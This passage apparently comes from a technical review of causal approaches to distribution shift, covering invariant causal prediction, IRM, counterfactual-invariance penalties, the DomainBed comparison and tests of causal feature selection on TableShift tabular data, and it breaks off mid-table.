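If each test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning a false cause. This is because the set of true parents passes its test with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it passes, the features shared by all accepted sets can only be true parents. The guarantee holds however little the environments differ, since with too little variation the method returns no causes. It requires that the target's own mechanism stays the same and, in the basic version, that no hidden confounder links the target to its parents.

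An expert can use the same test on one hypothesised set of parents. A rejection means that the set or one of these assumptions is wrong. Extra arrows go undetected here too, because the true parents together with any non-descendant of the target still have a stable relation to it. A missing arrow goes undetected if the omitted cause behaves the same way in every environment and is independent of the listed parents.

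### How well invariance tests work

Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from each of 100 kinds of linear system. Their method kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, whereas every other method had a rate of 40% or more in some systems. The tradeoff was that it often named too few causes. It was best at finding the exact set of parents in 23 of the 100 systems, while LiNGAM, which does not control errors in this way, was best in 54.

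Peters and colleagues also applied their method to the yeast data with single-gene deletions, checking each predicted cause against a deletion that the method had not used. Six of the eight predicted effects were correct, meaning that deleting the first gene pushed the second gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and the competing methods got one or two of their eight strongest predictions right. This is strong evidence that the method finds real effects. But the settings were meant to keep the chance of even one error at 1%, so two apparent errors suggest that the assumptions did not hold exactly. Peters and colleagues expected some nonlinear relations and hidden confounders. Chance could also make a correct prediction look wrong.

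Invariant causal prediction can split data at a quantile of a variable, as long as the target cannot affect that variable. In data on 4,739 American school pupils, Peters and colleagues divided the pupils at the median distance from home to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. The target was whether a pupil later received a bachelor's degree, and a later degree cannot affect where a teenager lived. Of 8,192 sets of features, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two features had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Both effects are plausible, but there is no known graph to check them against.

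Nonlinear relations make the method less reliable. Heinze-Deml and colleagues built a system where the test for linear models accepts only one set of features, which includes an effect of the target. Their nonlinear version replaces that test with more flexible tests of whether the target is independent of the environment, given the features. By Shah and Peters's theorem, none of these tests can have a guaranteed false-alarm rate in general. In simulations, a fairly robust choice was to fit one nonlinear model to all the data and test whether its residuals had the same distribution in every environment. Finding the causes became difficult when the target had more than two parents.

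Heinze-Deml and colleagues also used the method to study fertility rates, with continents as environments. Three sets of features passed, but no feature was in all three, so the method identified no causes. However, each set included either infant mortality or mortality under the age of five, which were too similar for the data to separate. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is probably a cause.

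They also left out one continent at a time and predicted how much fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. Prediction intervals that combined all the accepted models had a nominal coverage of 80% and contained the true change for 88% of the countries. Intervals from a random forest with all the features contained it for 61%. The accepted models were therefore useful for judging uncertainty on a new continent, even though they did not identify a single graph.

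Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, train a network to summarise the inputs while choosing between three causal structures. If the target causes the inputs, the summary should be independent of the environment given the target. If the inputs cause the target and a hidden confounder acts on the inputs, the target should be independent of the environment given the summary. If a hidden confounder affects the target and some of its effects, the summary should be unconditionally independent of the environment. The method favours the structure whose condition the network can satisfy while still predicting well.

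Behnam and Wang report that the test recovered the true structure on synthetic data and partly synthetic data from known networks. It distinguishes between three broad patterns, so it could not show whether age affects other illnesses in the trauma patients' graph. It also needs environments that differ in the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the inputs given the target, and the distribution of the target given the inputs. Splitting a single dataset at a quantile of one feature cannot produce the last of these differences.

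## Benchmarks with planted spurious correlations in images and text

A mask works on a table because each column holds one causal variable. An image's inputs are pixels, and the same pixel position can show a cow in one photograph and grass in the next, so no fixed mask can remove the background. Text has the same problem, since one sentence can convey both a reviewer's opinion and the film's genre.

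The causal graph for images or text connects hidden factors such as shape, background and tone. Engineers can use it to constrain the network's representation (the numbers it computes from an input before the final prediction) or to generate new training examples. Researchers test both approaches on benchmarks with planted spurious correlations. They make an attribute that should not matter, such as colour, correlate with the label in the training data, then weaken or reverse the correlation in the test data. Because they planted the correlation, they know at least that part of the true graph.

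### How a graph implies a penalty

Behnam and Wang's method uses independences to choose between causal structures. An engineer who already knows the structure can instead impose the matching independence during training. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues showed which independence to impose for a label Y and a nuisance attribute Z in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021).

The goal is a predictor whose output would stay the same if Z had been different. Training cannot enforce this directly because nobody observes the same text with both values of Z. But such a predictor can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect, and the causal graph implies an independence between that part and Z that can be tested on ordinary data.

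Suppose the task is to predict a film review's star rating from its text, and Z is the film's genre. The rating and the genre both shape the text, and they are correlated because fans of some genres rate more generously:

clean part of the text ← rating – genre

The clean part is related to genre only through the rating, so among reviews with the same rating, the prediction f(X) should be independent of genre (f(X) ⊥ Z | Y).

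Now suppose the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Here the text affects the label. People who review books may be more upbeat and also get more helpful votes, which makes the type of product a hidden confounder:

clean part of the text → votes ← product type → sentiment

Two arrows point to the votes, so the clean part is independent of sentiment across the whole dataset, and the right condition is f(X) ⊥ Z. But the clean part and sentiment are not independent among reviews with the same label. For example, a helpful review is more likely to be well written if the product's buyers seldom vote, so writing quality and product type are correlated among helpful reviews.

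To impose either condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss + λ × MMD(f(X) where Z = 0, f(X) where Z = 1)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This penalty is the unconditional version. The conditional version computes the distance separately for each label and adds the results.

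Using the wrong version of the penalty can make a good predictor much less accurate. In an invented example, half of the film reviews are of comedies, and 90% of those are positive, compared with 10% of the others. A perfect classifier therefore outputs "positive" for 90% of the comedy reviews and 10% of the rest. The unconditional penalty penalizes this difference, and a classifier that removes it completely can be at most 60% accurate, even if the text makes the rating obvious. The conditional penalty is zero for the perfect classifier.

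The direction of the arrow between text and label does not always determine which condition is right. If the correlation comes from how reviews entered the dataset instead of from a confounder, the conditional version can be right even when the text causes the label. Both conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy the right one and still depend on Z.

### Results on text

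Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews. In one test they attached a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "a" in some reviews, so that the suffix correlated with the rating. They then switched the suffix in test reviews and counted how often the predicted rating changed. With the conditional penalty, which matches the causal graph for this test, the prediction changed in 1.4% of cases. The lowest rate with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and strengthening that penalty further made accuracy on ordinary reviews very low.

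Another test used the star score as the nuisance attribute, and the label was either the helpfulness of the review or whether the product was tagged as clothing. Label and score agreed in 30% of the training cases. When they agreed in 80% of the test cases, the helpfulness predictor trained without a penalty did worse than chance. The penalty that matched the graph gave the best accuracy under shift for both labels, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training data. On the clothing task, the unconditional penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

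The most persuasive text result uses a correlation that nobody planted. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, pairs whose second sentence contains a word like "not" are much more likely to be labeled "contradiction". The annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with a small drop in overall accuracy, while the unconditional penalty did no better than ordinary training. The causal knowledge here came from how the dataset was made, which is often easier to find out than a full causal graph.

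### Results on images

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended the approach to several attributes at once. An attribute may be independent of the label, caused by it, or linked to it by a confounder or by selection. They proved that no single independence condition is right for all these cases, so any method that always imposes the same one must fail on some dataset. With their method, CACM, the user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and the method imposes the matching condition.

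One of their benchmarks is Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits in two colours. The label depends on the digit's shape, but with enough noise that shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The other benchmarks use photographs of toys under different lighting and from different angles, and Waterbirds, which has land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. These are test accuracies in per cent:

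| Benchmark | ERM | Best of 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits, both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys, angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys, both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds with weather effects, worst group | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

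CACM's gains are large for colour, lighting and background, which are correlated with the label in training. It does no better than the best existing method for rotation and viewing angle, which have no such correlation.

Kaur and colleagues also imposed wrong conditions on the lighting task. Making the representation independent of lighting without regard to the label gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the right condition. This wrong condition still beat ERM, but its accuracy fell below 40% as they increased the penalty's weight, whereas the right condition was not sensitive to the weight. In the main experiments, they used validation data from the test distribution to choose settings, which an engineer preparing for an unknown shift would not have. The method also needs labels for the nuisance attributes, but not a full graph.

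The right condition for lighting was independence given both the label and the training environment. Conditioning on the label alone gave 79.7%, because the environments contained different toys and so the causal features varied between them. On the coloured digits, where the causal features did not vary between environments, the two conditions gave almost equal results, at 70.4% and 69.7%.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives a small example of the same problem. The label is 1 when a hidden cause c is at least zero. The inputs are x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where the offset a is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 0 in the test environment. The range of c also differs between the training environments, so that x₁ has the same distribution in both for each label. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore satisfies the conditional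 independence and makes no training errors, but its test accuracy is 62.5%. A classifier that uses the difference x₁ − x₂, which equals c, is 100% accurate in every environment but violates the condition.

To fix this, they require the same representation for inputs that come from the same object, such as two photographs of one item. On simulated data with one stable and one unstable feature, their method reached 77.8% test accuracy, compared with 57.6% for ERM and at most 64.7% for methods that imposed an independence condition. But their method matched inputs by the true value of the stable feature, which is close to giving the network the answer.

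### Generating new combinations

The alternative to a penalty is to add training images that break the correlation. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, assume a graph in which an object's shape, its texture and the background have separate mechanisms. They train a network for each and combine the outputs:

image = mask × textured object + (1 − mask) × background

The mask outlines the shape. Sampling a separate class for each part produces images such as one animal's shape with another's texture. A classifier trained on both these images and real photographs relies less on texture or background. Sauer and Geiger report better out-of-distribution robustness but slightly lower accuracy on the original task.

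*Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) builds the graph into the predictor instead. Its model has two hidden factors, s and v, that both affect the image x. Only s, which might be an object's shape, affects the label y, while v covers everything else, such as the background. The mechanisms p(x | s, v) and p(y | s) stay the same across environments, but the joint distribution p(s, v) may change. For an unknown test environment, one version of the model replaces p(s, v) with p(s) × p(v), which removes the correlation between object and background.

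In an invented example, desks and beds are equally common, and so are bedrooms and workspaces. In training, 90% of beds and 10% of desks are in bedrooms. A blurred photo is clearly of a bedroom, and the outline of the object in it is twice as likely for a desk as for a bed. Under the training distribution, the probability that the object is a desk is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If object and room are treated as independent, it is 67%. The second figure is safer if furniture may be in either room, but the first is correct for homes like those in the training data, so using the second reduces accuracy there.

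Liu and colleagues reported that their model was mostly more accurate than existing methods on real image tasks. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the model can separate s from v using a single training environment. Those conditions are essential, since Mahajan and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, different choices of the causal features can produce exactly the same data, even when the data includes interventions on the environment.

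### Invariant risk minimisation

Many methods use several training environments in place of a graph. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It looks for a representation φ on which the same final classifier w is the best one in every environment. In the version that Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, use, training minimises the average over environments of

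Rₑ(w ∘ φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w ∘ φ)‖

where Rₑ is the error in environment e. The second term is the size of the gradient with respect to w. It is zero when no small change to the final classifier would lower the error in that environment. On the coloured digits, a colour predicts the label with 90% confidence in one training environment and 80% in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. Shape gives 75% in each, so a representation of shape satisfies the condition.

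IRM can fail to remove spurious features unless there are more training environments than spurious features. It can also miss causes, as invariant causal prediction did in the earlier example when it returned only one of two. Salaudeen and Koyejo proved that a representation of only some of the causes may look invariant in training and then fail when an omitted cause shifts.

They fix this using a graph in which causes affect the label and the label affects its symptoms. The graph implies that, within each environment, causes and symptoms are independent given the label. Their network learns one representation for causes and another for symptoms, and they penalise any remaining dependence between the two. Its average accuracy was similar to other methods', but it was more accurate in the worst environment.

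### The DomainBed comparison

All these methods need to be compared with a strong baseline, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) showed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare ERM with eight methods for learning from several environments on seven image datasets. They gave every method the same network architecture and the same number of tuning attempts, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

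The result depended on how they chose each method's settings. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the possible test environments:

| Validation data | ERM, all datasets | Best rival, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training environments | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| From one training environment held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
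| From the test environment | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average. IRM had a clear advantage on the coloured digits, but only when the validation data came from the test environment. On the other six datasets, with the same validation method, IRM's accuracy averaged about 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

None of these methods received a known graph, so DomainBed does not directly test the robustness claim. It does affect how we should read the results for CACM, which also relied on validation data from the test distribution. The right comparison for CACM's 70.4% on coloured digits is the last row of the table, where IRM also does well, although the two studies average over different test environments.

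Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied ordinary data augmentation to the real photographs, including random colour changes, and they describe augmentation as a way to remove features. An engineer who knows that colour is irrelevant can therefore get some of the benefit of a causal graph by randomly recolouring the training images. DomainBed's augmentation already built some of this knowledge into ERM.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

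Defenders of causal methods reply that on most of these datasets, a network loses no accuracy by using spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this explains both ERM's success and a pattern called accuracy on the line. In this pattern, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They derived conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and found that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line.

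In the linear example from the section on theory, if the strength of the symptom falls only from 1 to 0.8, the all-feature predictor's error is 0.62 and the causal predictor's is 1. Relying on the symptom therefore improves accuracy both in training and under this shift. A benchmark with only such mild shifts would make the causal predictor look useless.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that in all their datasets except the coloured digits, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. In PACS, for example, a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has to recognise sketches. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls this a diversity shift and distinguishes it from a correlation shift, in which the link between label and attribute changes. Using a causal graph to remove the effect of colour would not obviously help a network recognise sketches.

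The coloured digits are a good test of the reply, because their shift does penalise the spurious feature. ERM and IRM still tied on them when the validation data came from the training environments. When colours are reversed only in the test data, a classifier based on colour is right on average 85% of the time in the training environments, and one based on shape only 75%, so the colour classifier scores higher in ordinary validation. The reply therefore explains only part of the failure. Even on a suitable benchmark, researchers need a way to choose a method's settings without rewarding the spurious feature. A graph may help with this too. Salaudeen and Koyejo found that selecting models by how well they satisfied the graph's conditional independence worked better than standard validation.

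Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset on existing benchmarks. They then searched the shifted test data for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data was 0.86 across all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart. For PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

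A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues used separate groups of models for the search and the final test. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Wrong labels could also explain the negative correlations, since a better model will more often disagree with a wrong label, but the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation, which is evidence against this explanation. The chest X-ray result is good evidence that an average can hide a systematic failure, but a correlation of −0.60 does not measure how much accuracy falls, and the search does not identify which feature is responsible. The PACS subset is small, so it is much weaker evidence that the benchmark is responsible for ERM's success.

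Planting a spurious correlation establishes which feature is responsible for a change in accuracy. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) planted one between colour and vehicle type in images of buses and trucks. Strengthening the correlation from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy for trucks by 4.2% under the training conditions and lowered it by 21% on unbiased images.

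### Large pretrained models

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods that align representations, look for invariant predictors or augment data still do not consistently beat ERM under fair model selection. Ensembles, which combine several networks or average their weights, beat ERM by a large margin without needing a causal graph. Vuong and colleagues suggest that alignment penalties can discard information about the causes, while ensembles help to preserve it.

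Unlabelled data from the new environment is another substitute for a graph. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that use a very small amount of it. Some older methods did worse than ERM, because matching the overall distributions of representations across environments can align backgrounds or colours instead of causal features. The paper's own method improved on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on a dataset of faces and 6.6% on coloured digits.

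Pretraining makes the benchmarks harder to interpret because a network may already have learned from labelled images that resemble the supposedly new environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore recommends replacing the usual supervised pretraining with self-supervised pretraining or none, and testing on several new environments instead of one. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen objects to the common assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

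*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used examples of spurious correlations to fine-tune two open models that answer questions about images (11 and 7 billion parameters). As the training set covered more kinds of spurious correlation, both models became more accurate on kinds they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary images. This trade-off may be different in larger models. The training used misleading images, not a causal graph, so the result does not show whether a correct graph would prevent the loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

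A language model's accuracy under one distribution shift is a poor predictor of its accuracy under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) measured the correlation between accuracies on pairs of shifted test sets after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. For the same model, the correlation could be strongly positive for one pair of test sets and negative for another, and its sign for a given pair could differ between models. A method that withstands a planted colour shift therefore still needs testing on the shift its users expect.

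## Real data with natural shifts

Researchers can plant a correlation in the data and then break it to test whether a method copes with that one change. To learn whether such changes matter in practice, they need data whose distribution shifted naturally, such as records from another region, year or group of patients. They don't know the true causal graph behind such records, so they have to rely on expert judgement or on graphs estimated by algorithms.

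Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared predictors that use only likely causes with predictors that use every recorded feature. The causal predictors did not do better on data from new domains in any of the 16 tasks.

### The tasks and the sorting of features

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with natural shifts, and two come from earlier work. They cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, the models train on some groups of people (the training domains) and face a different group in the out-of-domain test. These are six of the tasks, with the number of features in each set:

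| Task | What separates the domains | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | region (New England held out) | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | education (no high school diploma held out) | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | region (the South held out) | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hypertension | weight (overweight and obese held out) | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
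| Hospital mortality | insurance (Medicare held out) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, official sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They labelled a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal set contains the causal features, features that probably both affect the target and are affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the target. They labelled a feature anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

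The diabetes task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. The causal features are education, sex, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking and mental health are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change them. For example, people with diabetes have a reason to eat better, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and current health insurance.

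### Training and selection

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and a range of methods designed for robustness. On the eight tasks with at least two usable training domains, they added five causal methods, including IRM. They ran 50 tuning trials for each method and kept the settings with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains. An engineer could follow this rule in practice because it needs no data from the test environment, unlike the rule that gave IRM its advantage in the DomainBed comparison.

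They then recorded each chosen model's accuracy in and out of domain. Within each feature set, they discarded any model that another one beat on both measures. The remaining models form a Pareto frontier, the best available combinations of the two accuracies. The main results compare these frontiers.

### Results

On all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, within the error bars. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well on every task as models with the smaller set of causal features. On seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight.

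Nastl and Hardt also tested whether causal predictors lose less accuracy in a new domain. They measured the shift gap, which is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less for models using all features than for models using only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the models predicted the most common label. On 15 tasks, the gaps for all features and for the arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

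Nastl and Hardt plot their accuracies without listing them. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give figures for models that they tuned on some of the same tasks. They do not state the feature set, but it was presumably the full one. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| Task | Ordinary network, in domain | Out of domain | Gap | IRM, in domain | Out of domain | Gap |
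|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.7 | 83.2 | −4.4 | 42.5 | 43.5 | +0.9 |
| Income | 82.9 | 81.5 | −1.5 | 67.9 | 60.2 | −7.7 |
| Unemployment | 97.3 | 96.0 | −1.2 | 96.6 | 94.8 | −1.8 |

The shift gap is hard to interpret without the accuracies. IRM has the best gap on the diabetes task because it failed to learn, and its accuracy varied by more than 30 points between runs. On the income task, its accuracy was the same in all five runs, which suggests that it gave everyone the same label. A model that does this can lose 7.7 points of accuracy in New England because the share of people with high incomes is different there.

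The choice of features can also matter more for some tasks than for others. In Nastl and Hardt's plots, out-of-domain accuracies span about one percentage point for diabetes and about 20 for income.

More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant in domain, and on two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. The combination can help because a symptom that is of little use alone can be informative alongside the causes. A symptom also limits the loss of accuracy when the target's own mechanism changes, as in the earlier example where the effect of a cause reversed.

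None of the causal methods improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features. The features that causal discovery algorithms selected never beat the arguably causal set either. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, which tests conditional independences, did so in four of 14. For unemployment, PC returned the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause, although it is more plausibly an effect.

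### Checking for mistakes in the sorting

One wrongly labelled feature could have distorted the comparison, so Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. They trained about 510,000 models in total, including those for these checks.

The one exception was ASSISTments, the task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Some subsets of the features performed better in new schools than the full set did, and all of these subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is clearly a cause of whether the answer is correct, so the exception does not favour causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt do not explain it. Schools may differ in which skills they teach well, in which case the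 target's mechanism would differ between schools.

A revised version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) uses their lists of causal features to test a method on six TableShift datasets. The method looks for features with a stable relation to the target, and it selected causal features more often than chance on four of the six datasets. This is modest evidence that stability across real domains can help identify causes, but it does not show that using only those causes improves accuracy.

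### What follows from the comparison

Nastl and Hardt conclude that typical tabular data is unlikely to satisfy the assumptions of the minimax theorem, so they do not think their results contradict it. They also conclude that advocates of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks on which those methods succeed. They compare the situation to social science, where few researchers expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved student results much more in Tennessee than in California.

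They also suggest why using all the features might work so well. If the domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best all-feature predictor is the same in every domain, by the same reasoning as for quantile splits. Boosted trees can often come close to that predictor on tables with few features.

The comparison is strong evidence about which features to use with datasets like these, but weaker evidence about whether a correct graph helps. The theorem concerns a predictor that uses all the target's parents, but the causal set for diabetes leaves out obesity, diet and exercise. The arguably causal set is probably closer to the true parents, but its shift gap was about the same as the full set's. Other parents may be missing from the data altogether.

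Some of the sorting is also debatable. Nastl and Hardt treat health insurance as an effect of diabetes, because patients have a reason to get insured. But insured people may also see doctors more often and so be more likely to be diagnosed. Their checks cover single sorting mistakes, and the random subsets cover some larger ones, but neither could add a cause that nobody recorded.

The shifts may also be too mild for causal features to help. In the linear example with one cause and one symptom, the symptom had to lose more than 60% of its strength before dropping it helped. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features also did best only under a strong shift. Each task has only one out-of-domain test set, whereas the theorem is about the worst of many possible shifts. These averages therefore don't rule out a benefit from causal features for a hospital that fears a rare but drastic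 change.

### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the domains differ in the distribution of a hidden confounder. In the food stamps task, for example, state policies and local economic conditions could affect both the recorded features of a household and whether it receives food stamps. Let U be the hidden confounder, X the recorded causes and Y the target. The relation that a causal predictor learns is

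P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X)

where the sum runs over the values u of the confounder. The second factor changes when U becomes more or less common, so a predictor that uses only X goes wrong in a new domain, as in the earlier example of smokers in dusty trades. Another feature can help if it contains information about U, even if it has no effect on Y. Such a feature is called a proxy.

One of their simulations uses these equations:

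U := μ + noise
X := 0.3U + noise
Y := X − 2U + noise

The mean μ is −2 or 2 in the training environments and 0 or 4 in the test environments. If all the noise variances are 1, Y rises by 0.45 for each unit of X within every environment. But the training environment with higher values of X has much lower values of Y, so a regression on the pooled training data has a slope of −1.07. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues found that IRM and two other methods designed for robustness failed in the same way in a similar example.

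Now add a proxy W := U + noise, again with variance 1. It is stronger than the individual proxies in their simulation, which makes the effect easier to see. The equations imply these mean squared errors for predictors fitted to the training data:

| Inputs | Training | μ = 0 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, pooled regression | 14.8 | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| X, with its true coefficient of 1 | 21.0 | 5.0 | 69.0 |
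| X and the environment's average X | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| X and the proxy W | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| X and U | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Predicting Y from the exact causal effect of X gives the largest error in the table when μ = 4. Adding W reduces the error in both test environments, although a causal predictor would leave W out because it is not a cause of Y.

The model in the third row needs no extra feature. It receives the average of X in each environment, which depends on μ, so it can adjust for the shift in U. An engineer could calculate this average from unlabelled cases in the new environment. The constant error of 4.7 depends on the equations being linear, since μ = 4 is outside the training range.

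A proxy is useful only while its relation to the confounder stays the same. If an agency changed how it records W, the predictor could become very inaccurate, just as a diagnosis that relies on weight loss does after a screening change. Whether to use a non-causal feature therefore depends on which is more likely to shift, the confounder or the proxy's mechanism.

### Is hidden confounding the cause in the real data?

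The example proves that the explanation is possible, but there is only indirect evidence that it accounts for Nastl and Hardt's results. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list possible hidden confounders for the benchmark tasks. Many of its suggestions are plausible, including the state policies in the food stamps example, but listing possible confounders does not measure their effects.

They also estimated four kinds of shift in eight TableShift datasets: in the features, in the target, in the features given the target, and in the target given the features. All the estimates were above zero, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. But the same shifts could occur without a hidden confounder if several mechanisms changed at once, including the one that generates the target.

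The estimates of the fourth kind of shift are also wrong for seven of the datasets. They measure how much information the domain adds about the target once the features are known. For a target with two values, this cannot exceed 1 bit, but the published figures for these seven range from 1.9 to 2.1. The four quantities must also satisfy an exact identity, and for diabetes the other three estimates imply a value of about 0.06, not the published 2.13. The relation between features and diabetes may therefore differ between the domains much less than the table suggests.

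Accuracy by feature set is more informative. Reddy and colleagues averaged their results over several tasks and five random choices of settings, without tuning. Each cell gives the accuracy in domain and then out of domain:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2, 69.9 | 84.8, 76.7 | 85.2, 77.0 |
| Ordinary network | 80.5, 69.7 | 81.9, 73.8 | 83.6, 73.3 |
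| Group DRO | 80.9, 69.6 | 83.8, 73.5 | 78.4, 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9, 61.2 | 68.2, 63.0 | 71.2, 64.9 |

For boosted trees, moving from the causal features to the arguably causal set raises out-of-domain accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding all the remaining features raises it by only another 0.3. Most of the gain therefore comes from features that may well be causes. This fits the simpler explanation, that the causal set left out some direct causes of the target, at least as well as the explanation based on proxies.

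The ordinary network and Group DRO did slightly better out of domain with the arguably causal features than with all features. The differences are small and the models were untuned, so they do not overturn Nastl and Hardt's result. But they suggest that removing features that are clearly not causes could sometimes help a neural network, even if it does not help boosted trees.

Reddy and colleagues also present a theorem to support learning a separate relation for each environment when a hidden confounder shifts. Its proof uses two inequalities about how much information the features and the target contain about the environment. Both can hold only if they are equalities, so the theorem covers a special case. The worked example does not depend on the theorem.

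A more direct test would use a dataset that includes a suspected confounder. Researchers could hide the confounder from the models, measure how much the non-causal features help, and check whether that benefit shrinks when they reveal it.

### Feature engineering on census data

Two more recent studies report gains from causal information under natural shifts. Both used graphs learned from data, and neither shows that the gain comes from restricting a predictor to causes.

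*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to guide the construction of new features, such as the product or ratio of two existing ones. It first estimates a graph of the features and the target with the discovery algorithm NOTEARS, then sorts the features into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and others. Three learning agents choose which groups to combine and how, and they receive a larger reward when a useful new feature draws on likely causes. The graph influences these choices, but all the original features remain available.

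They tested the method on Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks from US census surveys. The comparison methods were the raw features and GRFG, which also builds features with several agents but without a causal graph. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true positives found:

| Shift | Raw features | GRFG | Causally guided |
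|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 → 0.688 | 0.812 → 0.633 | 0.799 → 0.737 |
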